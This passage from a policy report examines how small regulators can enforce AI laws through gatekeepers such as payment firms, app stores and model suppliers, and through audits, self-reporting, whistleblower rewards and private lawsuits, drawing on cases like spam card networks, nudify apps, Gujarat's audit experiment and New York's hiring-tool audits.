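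Acting through suppliers suits the furniture shop much less well. The supplier of its CV software can see the rankings but not whether anyone in the shop reviews them, so it could detect poor oversight only by watching its customers closely.

Kraakman distinguished three gatekeeper roles. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, as a payment company does when it turns away a type of business. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A chaperone knows the client well and steers its behaviour over time. This is the most demanding role and the only one that would help the shop's applicants much.

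Badly designed liability can discourage gatekeepers from checking for abuse. In 1991 a US court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court believed that CompuServe did not check what subscribers uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a similar service, responsible for a subscriber's message because Prodigy did screen messages. Services could lower their legal risk by not screening, until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the next year. A model supplier would have the same incentive not to look for abusive customers if looking made it liable for those it missed. It would be safer to penalise gatekeepers for ignoring specific, well-founded notices.

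Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that even well-designed rules have weaknesses. Gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, they depend on the clients they are supposed to watch, and when several serve one client, each may rely on the others to catch what it misses. Tuch also examined a proposal to require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator in exchange for immunity. Broad immunity would leave a gatekeeper that has filed a report with little reason to keep checking, while narrow immunity would make reporting an extra burden on top of its existing duties.

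### Large firms as public enforcers

US agencies have also made very large companies police the businesses they deal with. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, calls these companies "enforcer-firms". Under agency orders, rules or guidance, Facebook monitors app developers' privacy practices, Citibank audits call centres for deceptive selling, and BP audits the operators of offshore oil platforms. The company writes a right to inspect into its contracts, and when it finds a violation, it must either end the relationship or press the other business to stop.

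The main advantage of using firms as enforcers is their staff. Goldman Sachs had about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the US consumer finance regulator had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Such a firm also already knows its business partners, and its regulator already supervises it, whereas an auditor would be another institution for the agency to watch.

Gatekeepers tend to have more power when they are paying the business they check. A company can dismiss an auditor who refuses to approve its accounts, but a call centre working for Citibank has no such power over the bank. *The New Gatekeepers* treats this as the advantage of the newer model over the older one. In AI, a large employer has this advantage when it hires a small recruitment agency and can insist on seeing how its software works. App stores, payment firms and model suppliers have less of it, because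 they earn money from the businesses they would have to cut off.

Some of this policing is for show. In one FTC case, a company had sent its telemarketer written reprimands, then explained that it had to "cover all bases so nobody can say that I never told them lol". Van Loo concedes that nobody has properly tested how well large firms regulate others, whereas at least one study found that more frequent government inspections cut factory pollution by about 3 percent. Van Loo's best argument is that if large firms don't police small ones, however imperfectly, small firms may get no oversight at all.

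### How card networks cut off spam sellers

The best measurements of what a gatekeeper can do come from research on spam. Around 2010, spam emails advertised pills, replica watches and pirated software, which customers mostly bought by card. Researchers placed test orders and found that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of spam-advertised goods. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but needed days or weeks to arrange a new bank account for card sales.

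This finding suggested a way to put the sellers out of business. A test purchase reveals which bank collects the money for a seller. The owner of the copied brand sends the evidence to Visa or Mastercard, which tells the bank to deal with the seller or pay a fine. The bank then closes the seller's account. It may also keep the "holdback", the share of a risky seller's revenue that a payment provider holds to cover refunds, commonly 10 percent for 90 to 180 days.

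*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years while brand owners were using this method. The researchers made 429 successful purchases in 676 attempts and obtained records of about 170 complaints. The table shows what happened to a programme after one of its card accounts fell out of use.

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
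|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| Went through a different bank | 45 percent | 69 percent |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18 percent | 21 percent |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and seldom ended their sales at once. But a seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank, and could forfeit more than $1 million that its old bank had held back.

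Complaints appeared to work against software sellers but not pill sellers. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded through 38 percent of the accounts that drew complaints, compared with 18 percent of the others. For pill sellers the figures were 13 and 18 percent. The numbers are small (the 38 percent is six accounts out of 16). McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference to one large software maker, which had pursued every programme and every new account it opened, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. People posted on Russian-language forums that the trade was over. The campaign against pill sellers was patchier, although one person who advertised for them still complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

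In response, sellers tried to stop investigators from completing purchases. Some phoned new customers, demanded a scan of an identity card, or sold only to people who had bought before. These precautions also drove away real customers, and one advertiser estimated that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. Others mislabelled their sales. The share of pill transactions with the wrong business code rose from around 10 percent at the start of the study to nearly 70 percent in its last two months. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

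Two programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling pirated copies of other companies' products, which left the first company with no right to complain. A public authority could avoid this problem because it can act on any breach of the law, whoever is harmed.

The same tactic could cost the image app's owner more than a fine would. If the app earns €40,000 a year and can't take card payments for three weeks, its owner loses about €2,300 in sales. If the owner also forfeits the 10 percent of sales that the payment firm held back over 180 days, that adds roughly €2,000. The total is €4,300, compared with a maximum fine of €2,800, and the authority can repeat the tactic when the owner opens a new account. This assumes that the payment firm treats the app as a risky business and acts on the authority's notice. The authority can do this without knowing the owner's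 name, since it needs only a test purchase.

### The robocall database

The FCC, the US communications regulator, collected almost nothing from its early robocall fines and now relies on controlling access to the phone network. Phone companies must file an entry in its Robocall Mitigation Database, with a plan for keeping illegal automated calls off their networks. Other companies may accept calls only from listed firms. A firm that loses its listing is therefore effectively disconnected from the US phone network, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

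In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 phone companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay listed. In August 2025 it removed 185 that investigators had identified as originating suspicious calls, carrying them or ignoring inquiries. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. They can return only if two FCC bureaus approve. The FCC (2026) removed 14 more on 2 September 2026 and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking their calls.

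For most of these removals, the FCC did not have to prove that anyone had made an illegal call. The August 2025 order, quoted in Cloud Communications Alliance's *DO NOT ACCEPT TRAFFIC LIST*, cited missing or incomplete plans. The FCC also removes companies that will not help an investigation. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a firm that lost its listing because it had certified, under penalty of perjury, that it would cooperate and then did not.

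These figures count companies and do not measure how many illegal calls the removals stopped. Some of the companies may have carried little traffic, and dishonest operators can file again under another name. The FCC (2026) acknowledged in July that bad actors could still get into the database and stay there, and it proposed stricter filing rules.

An AI authority could copy this design by requiring business customers to deal only with registered suppliers. The AI Act has a similar rule for public bodies, which will not be allowed to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. If private employers had the same duty, an unregistered supplier of CV software would lose its customers without a court case. The furniture shop would have to look up one entry before renting a program, which is much less work than registering itself. But such a rule would not affect apps sold to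 anonymous members of the public.

### "Nudify" apps

Image apps that "undress" people are the clearest AI example of enforcement through gatekeepers, because so many companies have had to decide whether to keep serving them. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, analysed 85 such websites. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over six months and might have been earning up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account.

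In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. That is a good result for one city office, but it took ten months, and new sites can still open.

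Advertising platforms were also a point of control. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher who co-founded Indicator, counted more than 8,000 adverts for one product, CrushAI, on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. About 90 percent of the traffic to its sites came from Facebook or Instagram. Meta removed adverts and accounts, but the seller kept returning, and in June 2025 Meta sued the company behind it, Joy Timeline HK, in Hong Kong. Meta also began sharing the web addresses of such services with other technology companies. The case shows that an advertising platform can have great power over a seller that relies on it for visitors, yet fail to use that power for a long time.

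App stores have been slow as well. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a small US watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps that could digitally undress people in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, despite both companies' rules against such content. Together the apps had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, of which the stores took a share. Many were general image or video editors, so most of those downloads were probably for other purposes. Within days of the report, Apple removed 28 of the apps and Google suspended several, all of which the stores' own reviewers had left in place.

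Gatekeepers seem less willing to act against large companies. In the same month, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce huge numbers of sexualised images of real women. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, but both apps stayed while X tightened its restrictions. The stores would probably have removed a small developer's app at once.

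Payment firms and hosts can have more effect. In May 2025, the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down permanently after a critical service provider dropped it. That month, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card processor over explicit content and banned models made to imitate real people. In August 2025, 47 US attorneys general asked card networks and payment services to do more against sellers of deepfake pornography.

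US federal law focuses more on the images than on the tools that make them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against those that do not. This helps a victim whose picture is on a social network, but does little about an app that makes the picture and sends it only to its customer.

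The EU's ban covers the tools themselves, but it has applied only since 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect. It may help small authorities most in dealing with gatekeepers. Before December, an official writing to an app store could often cite only the store's own rules, but now the official can cite a breach of EU law. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, also requires app stores and web hosts to deal with notices of illegal content.

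To find out whether the ban works, an authority could repeat the Tech Transparency Project's search every month, using the same search terms in the same stores, and make a test purchase in every app it finds. The number of apps still on sale would measure success better than the number removed.

### What AI model suppliers can do

Many small deployers use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier can refuse or close an account. Suppliers have three main ways to influence customers:

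- Customer checks. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify their identity with a government document before they can use some of its more advanced models.
- Usage policies. OpenAI's policies have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment without human review. Anthropic's have required businesses to tell people when they are talking to an AI system.
- Cutting access. A supplier can block a type of request, limit an account or close it.

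These contract terms overlap closely with the duties of the furniture shop and the clinic. But a supplier has little commercial reason to check whether a shop with fifteen employees obeys them, and it usually cannot tell because it sees only the rankings. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for US lawmakers, argues that rules aimed at suppliers work best for harms that anyone can recognise without context, such as sexual images of children. It adds that the deployer usually knows more when the harm depends on how someone uses the output.

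The AI Act requires suppliers to inform deployers and the businesses that build on their models, but gives suppliers few duties to police them. Providers of general-purpose models must already give those businesses documentation on what the model can do, its limits and its permitted uses. From December 2027, the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system such as CV software will have to supply usable instructions and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A provider that learns such a system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or disable it and tell the deployers. The Act does not oblige a model supplier to check who its customers are or to close the account of one that breaks the law.

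For a small authority, the most valuable of these duties is the one to correct the product, because a single order to the provider can fix a fault for every customer. Suppliers can also change the defaults. If a chatbot displays its notice unless the clinic turns it off, even a clinic that has never heard of the law will comply, and a clinic's decision to turn the notice off is some evidence of its motives.

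A stricter duty to monitor customers would reduce privacy. The clinic's patients may describe their symptoms to the chatbot, and the supplier would have to read those conversations or have software do so. Customer checks can also fail against determined people. In 2025 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, who allegedly used stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on its AI service and sold the access to others. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities.

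### Where open-weight models defeat this

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone can copy the files, remove the safety filters and run the model on their own computer. The licence may forbid sexual images of real people, but the developer has no account to close and usually does not know who the users are.

Zittrain described a similar loss of control in music sharing. Early services had a central company that a court could shut down. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a file-sharing company, had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newer networks didn't need a central company.

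Some points of control still remain, because most people download models from a few popular sites. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfake images of particular people, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Most were on Civitai, so the ban that followed its trouble with the card processor cut off much of the supply, but it could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

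Anyone who sells an image app needs to reach customers and collect money, whichever model the app uses. App stores, advertising platforms and payment firms can therefore block the business effectively even when the model supplier cannot. None of them can stop someone who makes images at home for his own use, and who is noticed only if he shares them.

### Lawful businesses cut off without a hearing

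A gatekeeper has a strong financial reason to drop a customer who might be innocent. Suppose a payment firm earns €60 a year from a small AI business and would spend €100 in staff time checking a complaint against the business. The firm saves money by closing the account, however weak the complaint.

US banks faced a similar incentive in Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. Its lawyers sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment companies to find those that knowingly handled money for fraudulent merchants. The operation had some success, including a $1.2 million settlement with Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina. But the US bank deposit insurer had earlier published a list of higher-risk merchant types that included dating services, coin dealers and gun shops alongside outright frauds. Payday lenders and gun sellers who said they had broken no law complained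 that banks were closing their accounts.

The insurer withdrew the list in 2014. An internal Justice Department review cleared the lawyers of misconduct in 2015, and in 2017 the department confirmed that the operation was over. How many lawful businesses lost their accounts because of it remains disputed. The episode is still a good reason for an authority to name a specific product and breach when it writes to a gatekeeper. If it lists suspicious categories instead, such as "AI companion apps" or "face editing", gatekeepers may drop everyone in them.

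A business that loses its account has few ways to object. Van Loo notes that American courts seldom treat private companies, even those doing public work, as part of the state, so the usual rights against officials do not apply. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that traditional gatekeeper theory also overlooks the rights of the people subject to gatekeepers and treats them as sources of misconduct.

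The EU's Digital Services Act partly protects operators. A host that removes content or closes an account for breaking the law or its terms must normally give reasons, and larger platforms, including the main app stores, must offer a way to appeal. Payment firms fall outside those rules. An authority can fill some of the gap by warning the operator at the contact address on the site, allowing a few days for a reply unless the harm is urgent, and issuing a formal decision, which a court can review, rather than an informal request. It should also publish how often it asks intermediaries to act. These steps take a few hours of staff time per case and would not delay action against an app that openly advertises illegal images.

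### Private power and displacement

The more a state relies on gatekeepers, the more influence it gives to companies that are already very large. Van Loo warns that they could write and enforce rules in ways that harm smaller rivals, and that monitoring gives them access to competitors' secrets. Amazon, for example, has a reputation for studying outside suppliers and then making the same products itself. A model supplier that also sells recruitment software would have an incentive to find fault with a small company that builds a rival product on its model. An authority can reduce this danger by deciding for itself who has broken the law and having the gatekeeper only carry out the decision.

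Violators may also move to less scrupulous suppliers, as some spam sellers did, but their customers may not all follow. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked customer records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. Forcing a seller to use a less convenient payment method may therefore remove a good part of the demand even if the seller stays in business.

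Changing AI models is much easier than changing banks, because a developer can often switch suppliers by editing a few lines of code, and customers may not notice. Model suppliers are therefore likely to be most useful against careless deployers, who will accept a safer default and have no reason to switch. Against someone who breaks the law on purpose, an authority will usually do better to start with the payment account, the app store or the adverts, and to check a few weeks later whether the seller has found a replacement.

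## Relying on auditors, self-reports, whistleblowers and private lawsuits

Gatekeepers can't easily see whether the furniture shop lets its CV software reject applicants without human review. An auditor with access to the software could find out, and so could the owner, an employee, or a rejected applicant whose lawyer can demand the shop's records in court. A small authority can leave much of the checking to these people, but it needs some staff to verify what they report, because each of them may have a reason to keep quiet or exaggerate.

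### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Compulsory audits shift the cost of inspection from the state to the firm. The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator. Plants chose their auditors and paid them directly. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

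Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had new rules:

- A lottery decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
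- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers measured plants in the same group, 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

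The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The false readings were therefore caused by the way the market paid auditors, not by a shortage of honest ones.

Plants also polluted less once the regulator received more accurate reports. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28 percent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest audit.

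The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Random assignment alone would probably not be enough, because a plant could still bribe the auditor it was assigned. In 2015 the regulator extended the reforms to the whole state, and its software now assigns auditors at random.

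Applying the same design to AI would not take many staff. Suppose 500 providers of high-risk software each submit one audit a year, and repeating an audit takes 20 hours. Repeating a fifth of them would take 2,000 hours, as much as 20 full cases. But the AI Act requires few outside audits that a regulator could repeat. When its high-risk duties start, a provider of CV-screening software will be able to assess its own system. Only some biometric systems, such as face recognition, will need an outside body's approval, and the provider chooses and pays that body.

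### What New York's bias audits contain

Under New York City's hiring-tool law, employers or their software suppliers choose and pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that Gujarat gave up. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 had published one.

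The work took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list of audits. Employers had posted them as web pages, slides and documents in different parts of their sites. Some had overwritten the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. Despite the yearly audit requirement, the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

The audits often revealed little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, appeared to show identical results for JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers.

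Auditors may use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports did. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores don't differ systematically between groups, so they can't show whether the hiring tool is biased.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. US regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also rejects 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6.

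Eighty-three percent of the audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. If these applicants resembled the others, the share was 28 percent.

Tools that score applicants raise another problem, because the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. The employer can publish an audit showing a ratio of 1 and still obey the law.

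One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Of their ten recommendations, the most useful for a small agency is that employers register each audit with the agency, in a machine-readable format, before they use the tool. A program could then check the arithmetic, which was sometimes wrong, and flag identical results from different employers. It could not verify that the underlying data were genuine. To check that, the agency would need a few people who can request the applicant records behind a random sample of audits and repeat the calculation, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

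### Firms that report themselves

When a firm reports its own breach, the authority doesn't have to find it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient the authority should be to firms that do this. If it checks firms with probability p and fines violators s, a violator that stays silent expects to pay p × s. A violator that cares only about money will therefore report itself if the penalty for self-reporting is at most p × s. If the authority sets that penalty at exactly p × s, violators expect to pay the same amount as before, so the same firms break the rule.

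Suppose an authority checks 10 percent of 1,000 firms and fines violators €30,000. Firms that report themselves should pay €3,000, which is the expected fine for a violator that doesn't report. If 300 firms gain more than €3,000 from the breach, they will break the rule whether or not the authority allows self-reporting. But if it does, those 300 firms report themselves and the authority checks 10 percent of the other 700, which reduces the number of checks from 100 to 70.

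Kaplow and Shavell also proved that an authority with self-reporting should always do some checking, even if checks are so expensive that it should do none without self-reporting. If checks are extremely rare, the penalty for reporting is tiny, so almost every firm breaks the rule and reports itself. The authority then has to check only the few firms that haven't reported, so its first checks cost almost nothing.

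The scheme's weakness is that the penalty for reporting can't exceed the fine a silent firm expects to pay. On the rough German figures used earlier, the Bundesnetzagentur could check 285 of 37,000 firms a year, or 0.8 percent. With a maximum fine of €30,000, a firm will report itself only if doing so costs less than about €230. A shop that saves €20,000 a year by not overseeing its CV software could pay that penalty and continue. If the authority also orders it to comply, reporting costs the shop €20,000 a year, so it won't report.

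Self-reporting therefore works much better for breaches that are already over, such as a faulty update that ranked one month's applicants wrongly, than for breaches that keep saving the firm money. The US Environmental Protection Agency tries to cover both kinds of breach through its Audit Policy. It can waive the punitive part of a penalty if a firm finds a breach through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, but it can still charge the firm for whatever it gained from the breach.

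Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants that had committed to police themselves under clean air rules. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. An AI authority would therefore do best to invite firms to report themselves before it has accused them of anything, and to inspect often enough that they expect it to notice violations.

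Firms can also report only the breaches they notice. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that many of these workers still lack the training and support to check for such problems. A shop with fifteen employees will usually know even less. The supplier of its AI system is a better source, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

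An authority that relies on self-reports still needs inspectors. Many of the Norwegian importers left violations off their self-reports, and a few random inspections each year would show how many violations go unreported.

### Rewards for whistleblowers and informers

An employee may know about a breach that the owner will never report. The US False Claims Act rewards employees who report a breach that cheats the federal government, such as a hospital billing a public health programme for treatment it never gave. The whistleblower files a lawsuit in the government's name, called a qui tam suit, which the court at first keeps secret. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A firm that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower typically receives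 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to whistleblower.law's *DOJ Reports Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries*.

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B* reports that settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, and that whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits while the government opened 401 investigations. More than $5.3 billion of the total came from whistleblower suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes large judgments that were still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson.

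The Johnson & Johnson judgment also makes whistleblowers look more able to succeed without the state. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* reports that 43 percent of the money from whistleblower suits came from cases the government had not joined, but the Johnson & Johnson case probably accounts for about 70 percent of that share.

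Rewards also attract people who have discovered nothing. In 1943 the US Supreme Court let a man collect a reward for a suit he was accused of copying from a criminal indictment. Congress cut the rewards the same year, and few people sued until it raised them again in 1986. In 2018 the Justice Department asked courts to dismiss suits by investors who had set up companies to sue healthcare firms. It said the investors had obtained information from witnesses by pretending to do research. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because they give government power to people nobody appointed, and the case went to appeal.

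These rewards, which Braithwaite wanted regulators with few resources to copy, do not fit small AI deployers well. The maximum fine for the furniture shop is €30,000, so a share of 15 to 30 percent would be €4,500 to €9,000. That is little compensation for losing a job, and in a shop with fifteen employees the owner could easily guess who had talked. Rewards make more sense for employees of software suppliers. For a small supplier with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty is €300,000, so an employee could receive up to €90,000. A tip could also reveal a fault that affects hundreds of shops.

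Small rewards can work when a breach is visible to passers-by. New York City pays people who film lorries and buses with their engines idling a quarter of the fine, often $87.50, and received more than 100,000 complaints in 2024. Officials have to check the videos. At ten minutes each, 100,000 complaints would take nearly 17,000 hours, more than half the time the Bundesnetzagentur plans to spend on market surveillance. Software can look for missing chatbot notices more cheaply than paid informers can.

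Current AI laws mostly protect whistleblowers without paying them. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, so an employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish someone for a protected report. Firms with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and workers at any firm can go straight to an authority. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, mainly for model providers' staff. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers, but not people who work for deployers.

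An authority that invites tips needs staff who can assess them and protect the senders' identities. If it takes six months to reply, other employees may decide not to report.

### Private lawsuits

A private right of action lets people sue over a breach without waiting for the regulator. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose data a company took unlawfully can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal costs. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

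The Act gives no agency the job of enforcing it, but it has changed how very large companies behave. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging feature and later shut down its face recognition system. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photos on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the US.

Many other defendants were ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle had estimated that it could owe $17 billion. At $1,000 per scan, a shop with 15 employees who each scan a finger four times a day could owe $15 million for a year of 250 working days. In 2024 the legislature limited claims to one payment per person, which cuts the shop's bill to $15,000.

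Lawsuits over websites that disabled people can't use show how private enforcement can become a nuisance. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets individuals sue businesses that are open to the public, and many courts apply it to websites. Claimants under the federal law can win a court order and their lawyers' fees but no damages. Some states also allow damages, which in California are at least $4,000 per violation. Claimants now file thousands of these suits a year, and a few law firms bring most of them, often with nearly identical complaints. Software finds the faults, such as images without a text description for blind visitors. Small online shops often pay several thousand dollars to settle because a defence would cost more.

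The faults are usually real, and no government agency has checked nearly as many websites. But the suits have done little for blind visitors in general. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scans the home pages of a million popular websites every year. It found detectable faults on 98 percent in 2019 and 95 percent in 2025. Many of those sites are outside the US, so the scans are only a rough test of the suits' effect. Some owners also paid for quick fixes that did not work. In 2025 the FTC required accessiBe to pay $1 million for claiming that its AI tool could make any website meet the accessibility standard.

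A right to sue over missing chatbot notices would probably produce the same kind of business. If 2,000 dental clinics lacked a notice and the law allowed €1,000 per breach, a law firm with software that scans websites could demand €2 million in an afternoon. Most clinics would add the notice, but many would pay more than the breach justified.

Lawsuits are more useful for breaches that outsiders can't see, because courts can order companies to hand over evidence. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. She also ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features, the sort of list New York City's department lacks.

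AI laws differ in whether they allow such suits.

| Law | Can a private person sue under it? |
|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | No, only the attorney general can |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | No, only the attorney general can |
| US Take It Down Act | No, the FTC enforces the platforms' duties |
| EU AI Act | It creates no individual right to damages, but people can complain to an authority and approved consumer groups can bring collective suits |
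| Illinois Human Rights Act, which has had specific rules on AI in employment since January 2026 | Yes, after a complaint to the state's human rights department |
| California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | Yes, if the breach injured them, for at least $1,000 per violation |

If only an attorney general can sue, small firms face no nuisance claims, but most breaches go unpunished when that office is busy. A compromise would allow private suits only over real harm, such as an unlawful rejection, and leave missing notices to the regulator. The law could also require claimants to send the regulator a copy of each claim, and let the regulator take over a strong case or ask the court to dismiss an abusive one, as the Justice Department can under the False Claims Act. The regulator would need a few lawyers to read the claims, and would have to publish clear guidance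 so that courts do not have to settle every doubtful point.

Private lawyers also choose defendants who can pay. A lawyer who works for a share of the compensation has little reason to sue the person with the image app. The authority should therefore keep its own investigators for cases like that one, and for breaches that harm many people too slightly for any of them to sue.

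## Writing rules that are cheap to check

A program can spot a missing chatbot notice in seconds, but an inspector may need 100 hours to find out whether a shop supervises its CV software. Auditors, informers and private lawyers can do some of that work. Legislators can remove much of it by drafting the duty differently, and regulators that cannot change the law can use guidance and standard forms to make compliance easier to check.

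### Two rules for the same power companies

Cynthia Giles headed enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2009 to 2017. Giles (2013) wrote that federal and state enforcers could not effectively police millions of facilities. Her later book, *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles, 2022), argues that the design of a rule affects compliance far more than anything enforcers do afterwards. When she asked people in the field to guess what share of facilities seriously break environmental rules, most said 5 to 10 percent. In nearly every programme with compliance data, the figure was 25 percent or more.

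Her best evidence comes from two air pollution rules for coal-fired power companies. The Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, capped the total sulphur dioxide that their plants could emit. A company needed one allowance for every ton it released, and companies could trade allowances. Several features kept the EPA's work small:

- Monitors measured emissions continuously, and companies reported the results electronically every quarter.
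- When a monitor failed, the company had to report an assumed figure, probably well above its real emissions, and buy allowances to match.
- Software flagged gaps and inconsistencies in the reports before they became violations.
- A company that was short of allowances at the end of the year paid an automatic penalty, which cost more than the allowances would have.

Reported compliance was over 99 percent, with very little enforcement.

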